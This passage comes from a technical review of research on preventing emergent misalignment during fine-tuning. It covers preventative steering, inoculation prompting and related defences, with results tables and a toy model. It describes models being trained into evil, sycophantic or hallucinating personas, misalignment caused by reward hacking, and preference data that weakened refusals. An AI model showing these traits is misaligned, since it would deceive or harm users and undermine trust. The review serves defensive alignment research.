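Before training, the model answered about 6% of the fact questions correctly, because some of the later events could be guessed from earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. The researchers then compared preventative steering with inference-time steering of the fine-tuned model, each at the coefficient that returned hallucination to the original model's score of about 20. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering, at a coefficient of 1.25, and 37% with inference-time steering, at 2.0. Inference-time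 steering also substantially lowered the MMLU score, which preventative steering largely preserved.

With hallucination matched between the two methods, preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points of accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning added, while inference-time steering kept 31. The losses probably have different causes. Under inference-time steering, the model still has the facts, and its accuracy would return to 93% if the steering stopped. The vector apparently suppresses newly learned facts along with invented ones. After preventative steering, the vector is already off, so the missing 14 points are facts that the model either didn't learn or became less likely to state.

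### Steering on harmless data

A developer often won't know whether a dataset teaches a bad trait, so it matters what steering does when the dataset doesn't teach one. The second test used three datasets: medical answers with mistakes, which induce bad traits; normal medical answers; and answers the model wrote itself, so that training on them would hardly change its behaviour.

Without steering, neither harmless dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, the evil score stayed at zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy barely changed.

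This result favours the account in which the weights compensate. The harmless data created no pressure towards hallucination for the vector to relieve, yet the finished model hallucinated less than the original. Grant and colleagues found a similar effect with optimism, which Qwen2.5-7B already shows strongly. The model's optimism score fell from 77.7 to 67.5 after training on optimistic answers with steering. Preventative steering can therefore change a trait that the dataset would not have changed, which may be a benefit for hallucination but could be a problem if the trait is useful in moderation.

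MMLU is a weak test for this kind of side effect. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model that had started saying "I don't know" too often in conversation could score as well as before.

### Comparing defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences from the point of view of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A customer may, intentionally or not, cause emergent misalignment by uploading a narrow dataset. The company wants to prevent this without spoiling the fine-tuning that customers pay for.

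The experiments used four datasets of 6,000 examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 90% of each dataset, and the rest was kept for testing. A judge model rated the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 open-ended prompts, made from eight questions in three formats. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model also answered questions from the field it was trained on, which tested whether it had learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

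They compared five kinds of defence:

- **A KL penalty** adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's: loss = next-token loss + λ·KL. They used λ = 0.1.
- **LDIFS** adds a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations, taken at every fifth layer.
- **Preventative steering** adds the evil vector at layer 20, with a coefficient of 5.
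- **Inoculation prompting** replaces the system prompt during training with "You are an evil, malicious assistant."
- **Interleaving** mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of the dataset.

They also developed a version of interleaving that selects the harmless examples. For each candidate, they compute the average loss per token under several deliberately misaligned models and under the aligned one, and score the example by the relative gap:

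score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + a small constant)

If the misaligned models average 1.5 and the aligned model 1.0, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models assign the answer a low probability, so training on it should counteract misalignment. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset being tested. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the final version, Interleaving++, filters them out.

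The table's first three columns show the 7B results as percentages of answers, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last column gives exact matches on a harmless task, answering questions in Faroese. Each underlying result comes from a single run.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training field | Correct in Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
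| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 40.3 |

Preventative steering gave the lowest rate of broad misalignment, slightly below Interleaving++, and produced far fewer incoherent answers. LDIFS had almost no effect, even though it also acts on activations.

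Preventative steering also worked well on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model more than four times as large. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 40.8% to 0.6% after training on the legal data and from 35.4% to 0.4% after training on the medical data. Inoculation prompting did much better than on the smaller model, with rates between 1.6% and 6.3% across the four datasets. Kaczér and colleagues had chosen the coefficient of 5 from the 7B model's results on the same four datasets and kept it for the larger model, so these results are also a useful check on whether the coefficient works for a model it wasn't tuned on.

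### What steering stopped the model from learning

Steering also reduced misalignment in the training field, but the effect varied greatly between datasets. The steered 7B model gave misaligned answers to 51.3% of the coding questions, almost the same as the undefended rate of 51.6%. On legal questions, steering lowered the rate from 22.7% to 3.9%. In the 32B model, it lowered the rate of bad medical advice from 64.3% to 3.2%.

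Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because they want a defence that lets the model learn the narrow task while preventing broad misalignment. Many developers, though, would be glad if their model didn't learn to give bad medical advice. The result suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code without moving far along the evil direction, while harmful legal advice depends more heavily on that direction, so steering blocks it along with the broad misalignment.

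A lower steering coefficient can sometimes reduce misaligned answers to general questions without reducing bad advice in the domain of the training data. On the medical data, a coefficient of 1 cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 2.5% and left bad medical advice at 52.6%, about the same as without a defence. A coefficient of 5 cut misaligned answers to 0.2% but also cut bad medical advice to 29.7%. On the legal data, both rates fell together, and even a coefficient of 1 reduced bad legal advice from 22.7% to 13.7%.

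On the code dataset, weak steering made answers to general questions less coherent. With a coefficient of 1, 55.1% of the answers were incoherent, compared with 19.0% without a defence and 3.4% with a coefficient of 5. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so trait scores are best read alongside coherence scores. The misalignment rate with a coefficient of 1 was 0.7%, but among the coherent answers alone it would be about 1.6%, which is still lower than the undefended model's 5.0%.

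The two harmless tasks test whether a defence interferes with learning in general. One, called OpSwap, is arithmetic with the symbols redefined. In its second tier, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 equals 8. The model got 30.0% of that tier's answers exactly right with ordinary fine-tuning, 34.9% with steering, and none with the KL penalty. The penalty failed because it holds the model to its original predictions, and the task requires very different ones. The other task uses Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and is a more realistic case of a task far from the model's earlier training.

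Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found that the Faroese score rose with the steering coefficient, from 40.7% without steering to 42.5% at 1, 45.1% at 2 and 48.9% at 5. The score varied between seeds by about a point or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reading comprehension in Faroese has no obvious connection to evil. They suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, but they don't test this, and they warn that the effect could be an artefact of their set-up. A run with a random vector of the same length would help to explain the gain. If the score rose by the same amount, the benefit would come from disturbing the activations during training rather than from the trait.

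Kaczér and colleagues conclude that Interleaving++ is the best defence overall because it preserves performance on both the harmless tasks and the narrow one. Based on their figures, though, steering looks like the better choice for a developer who only wants to prevent misalignment and doesn't need the model to learn the harmful examples.

### Datasets that teach two general habits

Riché and colleagues object to tests in which the model should learn a narrow behaviour but not its broad version, because a method that simply stops the model from generalising looks very good in them. They built nine set-ups in which the model learns two habits from the data, both of which generalise, and a successful method has to keep one and suppress the other. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

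Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering, again with a coefficient of 5, with inoculation prompting, concept ablation and a KL penalty on models from five families. Steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs on average. Concept ablation did worse, and the KL penalty did worst, even though they picked its best setting for each set-up. Kaczér and colleagues had found the KL penalty quite effective against emergent misalignment, but they computed it on the training data, whereas Riché and colleagues applied it to unrelated neutral text, so the two results don't directly conflict. The tests also had different aims, which probably matters as well.

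Riché and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which replaces the fixed vector with a small trained module:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real dataset.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The logic is the same as in preventative steering, but the adapter can change the processing at many layers and respond to the input, which a fixed vector cannot do. One version, in which the model learns when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept about as much of the wanted habit as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, and Riché and colleagues say the size of the improvement is uncertain.

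Three of the nine set-ups involve traits that a prompt cannot reliably draw out: a cipher the model hasn't learned, hate speech it refuses to write, and sycophancy in a base model, which has no training in following instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these set-ups, since it relies on the prompt producing the trait. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three, and the adapter methods, which require only that the trait can be trained, worked in all three. This matters because the most worrying traits are the ones that safety training has taught models to refuse to show.

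### Why the results on hallucination differ

In the fact-learning experiment, preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level. Grant and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect, as did *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), a safety audit that also measured how much of the trait remained.

| Experiment | Model | Steered layer | Hallucination, ordinary fine-tuning | Hallucination, with steering | Coefficient |
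|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 follow-up | Qwen2.5-7B | all | above 20 | about 20 | 1.25 |
| Grant and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 9 |
| Grant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | one, at similar depth | 99.2 | 98.5 | 3 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 89–100 | 77.3 | 3 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 89–100 | 94.6 | 3 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 89–100 | 70.0 | 3 |

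The range of 89 to 100 covers both traits that Tang and colleagues studied, hallucination and sycophancy, on all three models. Each data point comes from one run. The researchers chose the layer for the 14B model by scaling the 7B model's layer and did not test alternatives.

The experiments differ in at least three ways. First, the 2025 follow-up steered every layer, while the later studies steered one. Second, the follow-up trained on true facts, so the model could fit its examples by learning the facts, and hallucination was only a side effect. Grant and colleagues trained on answers selected for expressing the trait strongly, so their model was trained directly to hallucinate. Third, ordinary fine-tuning in the 2026 studies raised hallucination nearly to the top of the scale, which left much more for steering to prevent than in the follow-up.

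Grant and colleagues provide some evidence on the role of the data, though for a different trait. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on moderately evil answers and on intensely evil ones, steering at the same layer with a coefficient of 2 in both cases. Steering reduced the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 on the moderate data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on the intense data. Steering that protects almost completely against moderate data can therefore protect only partially against more intense data. However, the intense data also produced a higher score without steering, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the higher starting score.

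But intense data cannot be the whole explanation. Steering at one layer with a coefficient of 9 cut the evil score on the intense data to 2.8, while hallucination stayed at 86.0 with the same model, layer and coefficient. On Qwen3-4B, a coefficient of 3 cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5 but hardly affected hallucination. Something about hallucination, or about the vector that represents it, makes one-layer steering ineffective. Perhaps no single direction at one layer captures hallucination well. A confident wrong answer depends on what the model knows about the subject as well as on its manner, and the vector may mostly capture the manner.

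Raising the coefficient further is unattractive because steering already blocks some harmless learning while leaving most of the hallucination. Grant and colleagues trained on the hallucination data with every answer in capital letters, to see whether the model could still learn a harmless habit alongside the trait. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99% capitals, and steering at a coefficient of 9 produced 65%. Inoculation prompting, which they ran with two prompts, reduced hallucination further, to 60.7, but produced only 40% capitals.

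Steering every layer remains a plausible reason for the better result in 2025. Both later studies varied the coefficient, and Grant and colleagues also tried other layers, but their main experiments steer one layer at a time. A direct test would train the same model on the same hallucination data twice, steering one layer in the first run and every layer in the second, with both runs blocking the same amount of harmless learning. Until someone reports that comparison, the 79% accuracy in the fact-learning experiment is best taken as a result for mild, incidental hallucination, and it doesn't show that steering can protect a model from data full of invented answers.

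### Reinforcement learning and use by developers

All the experiments so far train a model to reproduce recorded answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. Emergent misalignment can arise in this setting too, so it matters whether steering works there.

Kaczér and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 1,000 school mathematics problems. They used GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times (four in this experiment) and learns from how the rewards for those attempts compare. The table shows accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds, with any vector or prompt removed.

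| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| GRPO | 90.7 |
| GRPO with the evil vector, coefficient 1 | 66.0 |
| GRPO with the evil vector, coefficient 5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91.0 |
| GRPO with 5% interleaved safety data | 91.3 |

At the lower coefficient the model gained nothing from training, and at the higher one it became much worse at mathematics. The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in both steered conditions.

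A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data, so the vector changes that data. With recorded answers, a steered model still trains on good text, however strange its own predictions become. But if the vector makes all four of the model's own attempts fail, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. Kaczér and colleagues did find that the reward collapsed during training with the vector. An evil prompt evidently did not prevent the model from solving the problems.

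The experiment measures only the damage that steering does, since the mathematics problems don't teach the model a bad trait. It also covers only one small model and one kind of task. Steering might do less damage if the vector were for a milder trait, or if the developer added it only when computing the gradient and not while the model writes its attempts.

Inoculation prompting has been tested in production reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that it reduced emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%. Reward hacking is the exploitation of flaws in how training scores the model's work. Riché and colleagues also note that a prompt asking for bad behaviour can lead the model to explore bad strategies during training, a drawback that resembles the problem with steering. The preventative steering results from Kaczér,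 Riché, Grant, Tang and their colleagues all come from research runs on open-weight models. They show that developers could use the method, but don't establish that any developer has used it on a released model.

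## What the interventions do to the training signal

A model that trains with an unwanted trait's vector added can end up with less of the trait than it started with, as the tests on harmless data showed. A toy model with a single number shows how. Let h be the activation along the trait direction, starting at 0, and suppose the training examples fit best when later layers receive 1. The developer adds ε during training, so the loss is

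loss = ½(h + ε − 1)²

The slope of this loss is h + ε − 1. Training moves h against the slope until the slope is zero, at h = 1 − ε.

| ε | First push on h | h after training | Loss before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The developer then removes ε, which leaves only h. If ε was 0 during training, the model has learned the trait. If ε was 1, the model hasn't changed, and if ε was 2, it has moved away from the trait by as much as ordinary fine-tuning would have moved it towards the trait. If the data don't show the trait, the best value of h + ε is 0, so h ends at −ε and the model moves away from the trait. This fits the fall in hallucination after fine-tuning with steering on harmless data.

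The same equation also predicts that the endpoint should depend on the strength of the vector but not on how much of the trait the model started with. A strong enough vector should reverse the first push, and the loss should be lowest at the strength where that push vanishes. Grant and colleagues measured the corresponding quantities in real models, mostly for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The toy model matches much of what they found, but it fails in ways that matter for understanding what steering does.

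### Strength, starting point and choice of vector

With a coefficient of 2, steering held the average evil score on the intense data to 33.3, compared with 91.7 without steering. But about 30% of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more, and its answers to one question about conflicts between groups ranged from 0 to 90.

Grant and colleagues also ran their capital-letters test on the evil data with a range of steering coefficients. The test measures how strongly steering blocks harmless learning.

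| Coefficient | Evil score | Capital letters in answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

With a steering coefficient of 1, the model still learns to write in capitals almost as well, but steering prevents only about a third of the evil behavior. With a coefficient of 3, the model hardly learns to write in capitals. Its answers remain coherent, so the vector hasn't simply broken the model. Strong steering seems to block much of what the evil answers have in common, including their style.

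The prediction about the starting point held up well. Grant and colleagues took the model that had already reached an evil score of 91.7 and trained it again on the same data. Without a defence, the score stayed at 91.4. Steering with a coefficient of 2 lowered it by 61.0 points, to about 30, and the reduction ranged from 8.9 points at a coefficient of 0.5 to 88.4 at 9. For every coefficient tested in both settings, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the same coefficient prevented in the original model. The final evil score therefore depended on the coefficient and hardly at all on the starting score, like h = 1 − ε in the toy model.

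Inoculation prompting did much less to a trait the model already had. In most of these experiments, each training example received one prompt drawn at random from a small set, and no set size from one to ten lowered the heavily evil model's score by more than 1.6 points. Single fixed prompts had some effect on a milder model with a score of 34.3. Continued training without a defence left that model at 30.3, training with single prompts left it at 25.5 on average, and steering brought it down to 2.1. Except for hallucination, the results for other traits were similar. For example, steering cut established pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9, while inoculation left it at 80.2.

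The direction of the vector matters a great deal. With a random vector of the same length, the model still acquired 98% of the evil score it reached without a defense, and with a sycophancy vector rescaled to that length it acquired 95%. Qwen3-4B provided another control by accident. It refused to write any evil answers, so its first vector separated refusals from ordinary answers, and training with that vector gave no protection. Grant and colleagues then computed a new vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers written by another model. Training with this vector reduced the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2.

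### The gradient along the trait direction

In a real model, the counterpart of the push on h is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to an activation:

g = −∂loss/∂h

This is the direction in which a small change to the activation would lower the loss fastest. The gradient cosine compares it with the persona vector v:

C = g·v / (|g||v|)

Grant and colleagues compute C for every token of the training answers and average the results. A positive value means strengthening the trait would lower the loss, and a negative value means weakening it would. In the two-number example, with v = (3, 4), a push of (1, 2) has a cosine of 11/(5 × 2.24) = 0.98, while a push of (1, −2) has a cosine of −0.45.

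On 200 evil training answers, before any fine-tuning, the average cosine at layer 20 was 0.0122. Adding the evil vector with a coefficient of 2 changed it to −0.0214. Both values are tiny because most of the gradient concerns other things, such as which word comes next. Each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.0122 for one token would therefore be indistinguishable from chance, but an average over thousands of tokens can show a small, consistent push.

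The random control vector created a push against itself, as any large disturbance would, but only the evil vector reversed the push towards evil. Inoculation prompts brought the cosine close to zero, at 0.0023, while neutral prompts left it at 0.0145.

Training changes weights, not activations, so the activation change that training produces may differ from the one g shows would help. An update made for one token also affects the others, because they all share the same weights. To check how closely the two changes are related, Grant and colleagues took a single training step on each of 100 evil answers, with and without the vector, and then measured how the activations had changed with the vector off. Steering turned the change away from evil for every answer at layers 20 and 24, and for 88% of answers at layer 16.

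The effect persisted to the end of training. The researchers removed all vectors and prompts, ran the finished models on the evil training text, and projected their activations onto the evil direction. Compared with the original model, the projection was 5.7 higher after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.2 higher after inoculation prompting, and 7.0 lower after steering. The toy model shows the same pattern for ε = 0, 1 and 2.

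The push also changed during training much as it does in the toy model. With the vector present, the cosine moved towards zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, as the weights adjusted. With the vector switched off for the measurement, it grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. In the toy model, the push without the vector likewise grows, from +1 at the start to +2 once h has reached −1. Further training of the steered model on the same data without the vector would therefore start with a stronger push towards evil than the original model's training did.

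However, projection onto the evil direction doesn't explain the steered model's score of 33.3. Its projection was lower than that of the original model, which scored 0. Fine-tuning must have taught the steered model to give evil answers in some way that this projection doesn't capture. A developer who checked only the projection would conclude that the steered model was less evil than the original.

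### Forcing the gradient up or down

The gradient and the outcome could be correlated because of a common cause, so Grant and colleagues also edited the gradient directly. They forced its component along the evil direction to point either away from the trait or towards it, or removed the component. The table shows evil scores after one pass through the data.

| Training | Direction edited | No edit | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
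|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil answers | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Evil answers, with steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Evil answers, with inoculation | Evil | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary answers | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

In the last row, training on harmless answers produced an evil model when the edit made every token push towards evil, although this also roughly halved the coherence of its answers. The same edits along a random direction did almost nothing to the undefended model. The sign of this component can therefore cause or prevent the trait.

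Removing the component from undefended training changed the score by only 0.4 points, so the model doesn't need it to learn the trait. One likely reason is that any weight update shifts activations in many directions at once. The training answers are evil throughout, so updates that make their words more probable can produce the trait even without the component.

Forcing the component away from evil removes a cause of learning, but it also adds a constant push against the trait. Over three passes through the data, the projection went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model produced gibberish. Under ordinary steering, the push fades as the weights compensate, and the projection settled at −30.2. With a coefficient of 100, this compensation failed and the model collapsed in a similar way. The score of 0.5 is good evidence of cause and effect but a poor measure of how much of steering's protection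 comes from the gradient along v.

In the steering row, removing the component raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which undoes about 30% of the 66-point protection. The rest of the protection remains without any push along the evil direction. This is consistent with a separate breakdown of how steering changes the gradient, in which Grant and colleagues estimate that at most about 8% of the change, measured by squared length, lies along the evil vector. It is still unknown what the rest of the change does.

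### Cancelled pressure

Preventative steering protects well only at strengths that reverse the push along the trait direction. The simplest explanation of the method is that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. In the toy model, this happens exactly at ε = 1, where the push is zero and h does not change. In the real model, the average push along the evil direction reaches zero at a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.75. If cancelling the push were enough, a coefficient of 1 should protect the model fully, but the evil score still reached 63.3. This agrees with the result of removing the gradient component.

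However, a larger reversal doesn't reliably give better protection. The table shows the gradient cosine before training and the trait score afterward for different traits and models.

| Trait and model | Coefficient | Cosine, no vector | Cosine, with vector | Score, ordinary fine-tuning | Score, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
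| Speaking Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 92.6 | 62.5 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

Steering stopped the model from learning Spanish without reversing the push towards it, although slightly weaker and slightly stronger vectors did reverse that push. Steering strongly reversed the push towards hallucination but prevented little hallucination. The model learned sycophancy almost completely, even though the push along the sycophancy vector started slightly negative. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single inoculation prompt moved the cosine only about a seventh as far as steering did, yet it cut the evil score to 0.9.

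The cosine is still a useful check before training, because computing it takes only one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples. It correctly predicted the effect of using the vector for the wrong trait. A strong evil vector made the push negative along both the evil and sycophancy directions, and it reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. A sycophancy vector of the same strength left the push towards evil positive, and the evil score fell only from 91.7 to 81.4. Grant and colleagues call the cosine a diagnostic with exceptions, which seems right given the table.

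### Explaining away the data

Another explanation is that the intervention "explains away" the trait. Evil answers are unlikely from a harmless assistant, so their loss is high, and training lowers it by changing the weights. When a temporary addition, such as an instruction to be evil, already makes these answers likely, the weights have little left to learn. If this explanation is right, the addition should lower the loss on the evil answers before training begins.

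Inoculation prompts lower the loss on the training answers. Grant and colleagues measured an average loss per token of 3.703 with no defence and 3.358 with the evil prompts, which makes the typical token about 1.4 times as probable. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.831. The evil vector with a coefficient of 2 raised it to 3.968, about as much as a random vector did (3.938). Steering lowered the loss only at coefficients up to 1, with a minimum at 0.75, but its protection kept improving at much higher coefficients. Steering can therefore protect a model while making the training answers harder to predict.

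The toy model behaves in the same way. Its loss falls from 0.5 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = 1 and rises again to 0.5 at ε = 2, where the trait ends up lower than at the start. The real model has an equivalent rule. The developer adds εv at every token, so by the chain rule the loss changes with the coefficient as

d(loss)/dε = −Σ g·v

where the sum runs over all tokens. The loss reaches a minimum where the total push along v turns from positive to negative. Beyond that point, a rising loss and a push against the trait are two descriptions of the same overshoot. The cancelled-pressure and explaining-away accounts are therefore less separate than they look. The loss measures the size of the model's errors, while the gradient cosine measures their direction along v.

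Steering and inoculation are still different methods. Grant and colleagues averaged the shift that inoculation prompts cause in each layer's activations and used the averages as steering vectors at those layers. Training with the vectors gave an evil score of 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the prompts. But the gradients under steering had an average cosine similarity of only 0.428 with the gradients under inoculation, compared with 0.665 for ordinary, undefended gradients. A prompt's effect on the activations depends on the text, and averaging discards that variation.

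### A cue for the training context

The protection might also come from a conditional rule. The model could learn to be evil when the vector or prompt is present, then behave normally once the developer removes it. If any distinctive cue could produce such a rule, a random vector should protect as well as an evil one. But training with a random vector left 98% of the undefended evil score, and training with random facts or neutral instructions as prompts left 97% and 95%. These results are strong evidence against that version of the explanation.

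When Grant and colleagues replaced the training system prompt with a different one, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the evil behavior that remained despite steering was therefore tied to the training context.

Inoculation shows another sign of cueing. When the training data consisted of evil answers in capital letters, a fixed prompt that asked only for capitals reduced the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. With three different prompts about capitals, the score was 80% of that level. Apparently, when a fixed prompt accounts for one feature of the data, the model can learn to associate the other features with that prompt too, and varying the prompt weakens the association. How far inoculation works as a cue therefore depends on the training recipe, and a low score after training isn't enough to identify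 the mechanism that produced it.

### Concept ablation and the meaning of zero

Concept ablation replaces the activation h with h − (u·h)u during training, where u is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. This sets the component along u to zero in the forward pass. It also blocks the gradient along u in the backward pass, which is the aim of the method.

Zero is an arbitrary value, though. If an activation starts with a projection of −3, deleting the projection gives h + 3u, which moves the activation 3 units towards the trait. That is the same operation as preventative steering with a strength of 3. If the projection starts at +3, the deletion steers away from the trait. The developer could just as well set the component to some other constant c:

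h → h − (u·h)u + cu

This blocks the gradient equally well for any c. Choosing the model's average projection would disturb the forward pass less than choosing zero.

Grant and colleagues measured an average projection of −22.9 on the evil direction at layer 20 for the original Qwen2.5-7B on evil training text. They warn that only differences between models are meaningful on this scale, so zero isn't neutral. Deleting the projection would move the average activation 22.9 units towards evil, about four times as far as ordinary fine-tuning on evil answers moved it. Chen and colleagues had suspected that concept ablation prevented evil and sycophancy in their experiments because it moved activations towards those traits, as preventative steering does.

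Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced concept ablation, later tested its effects on the activations and the gradient separately, using the Qwen and Mistral models from their original experiments. They first deleted the projection in the forward pass but let the full gradient through. This reduced misalignment nearly as well as the complete method on one model, but did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the other. On the second model, they then left the activations alone and removed only the gradient along the chosen directions, which recovered most of the complete method's effect. So concept ablation can work mainly through the activations in one model and mainly through the gradient in another.

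A possible reason is that zero lies on the misaligned side of the starting projection in one model but not in the other. Measuring the starting projections, or checking whether deletion alone makes the original model more misaligned, would test this. Until someone runs either test, calling concept ablation a neutral deletion is misleading, because the same formula may steer towards a trait in one model and away from it in another.

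The gradient-only variant succeeded, whereas removing the evil component in the forced-gradient experiments left the score at 89.6, possibly because the two experiments blocked different directions. Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so they blocked the ones that training had used. Grant and colleagues blocked a single persona vector computed from prompted answers. They also trained for evil directly, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect of learning something narrower. Blocking the gradient probably works only if the developer knows in advance which directions training would change, and finding them may require a trial run without the defence.

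Preventative steering requires that the added vector already produces the unwanted behaviour in the model. It doesn't have to be a vector that ordinary training would have used, because several vectors might each produce similar misbehaviour, and any of them could relieve the pressure to learn it. For a trait the model can't yet express, blocking a direction might be the better choice, though this is speculation.

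### Changing the reward

The idea of explaining away also applies to preference training, in which the data contain pairs of answers and the model learns to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward r with a penalty for departing from the original model:

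new probability ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, the original model is equally likely to give a flattering answer and a plain one, and the preference data reward flattery by an extra 1.1. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the trained model will give the flattering answer three times out of four. A vector or prompt that already makes the flattering answer three times as likely as the plain one during training would account for the preference, so the weights wouldn't have to change.

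The developer can also correct the reward itself. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept, which a probe or a steering vector reads from the activations:

r′ = r − λs

If s is 1.1 higher for the flattering answer and λ is 1, the two answers receive equal rewards. A larger λ makes training discourage flattery, and a negative λ strengthens flattery. The fourth method, filtering, removes the parts of the data that show the concept. Bhalla and colleagues treat all four methods as ways of removing one factor from the reward. This assumes that the reward splits into independent factors, one for each concept.

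The first tests of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B, with traits including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins planted in 5% of the training prompts. Training on the poisoned data taught the model these traits, and the interventions substantially reduced them. Filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality, which aren't tied to particular words.

A harder problem is knowing which concepts to target. Bhalla and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset, using groups of features from a sparse autoencoder. They then predicted which features would become more active after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes for patterns across the whole dataset, and 58% for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompts. From the comparison, they also found that some of the preferred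 answers complied with unsafe requests, and models trained on the dataset did become worse at refusing them.

When Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by steering on the chosen answers, the trained models responded less to the refusal vector than before. The researchers suggest that steering imposes one particular route at one layer, so training can lower the loss by counteracting it. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. Many of those answers were refusals, and the vector accounted for them, which weakened the training signal to suppress refusal.

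A small extension of the toy model shows why this matters for preventative steering. Let k measure how strongly later layers respond to the added vector:

loss = ½(h + kε − 1)²

With ε = 2, starting from h = 0 and k = 1, training can lower the loss by reducing either h or k. If both learn at the same rate, they end at h = −0.2 and k = 0.6. Most of the adjustment comes from a weaker response to the vector, and h moves only a fifth as far as it did when k was fixed. A LoRA adapter on every layer allows both changes. The fall of 7.0 in the evil projection shows that some adjustment happens before the vector enters, but not how much happens after it. Measuring how strongly the finished model responds to the evil vector would help to answer that.

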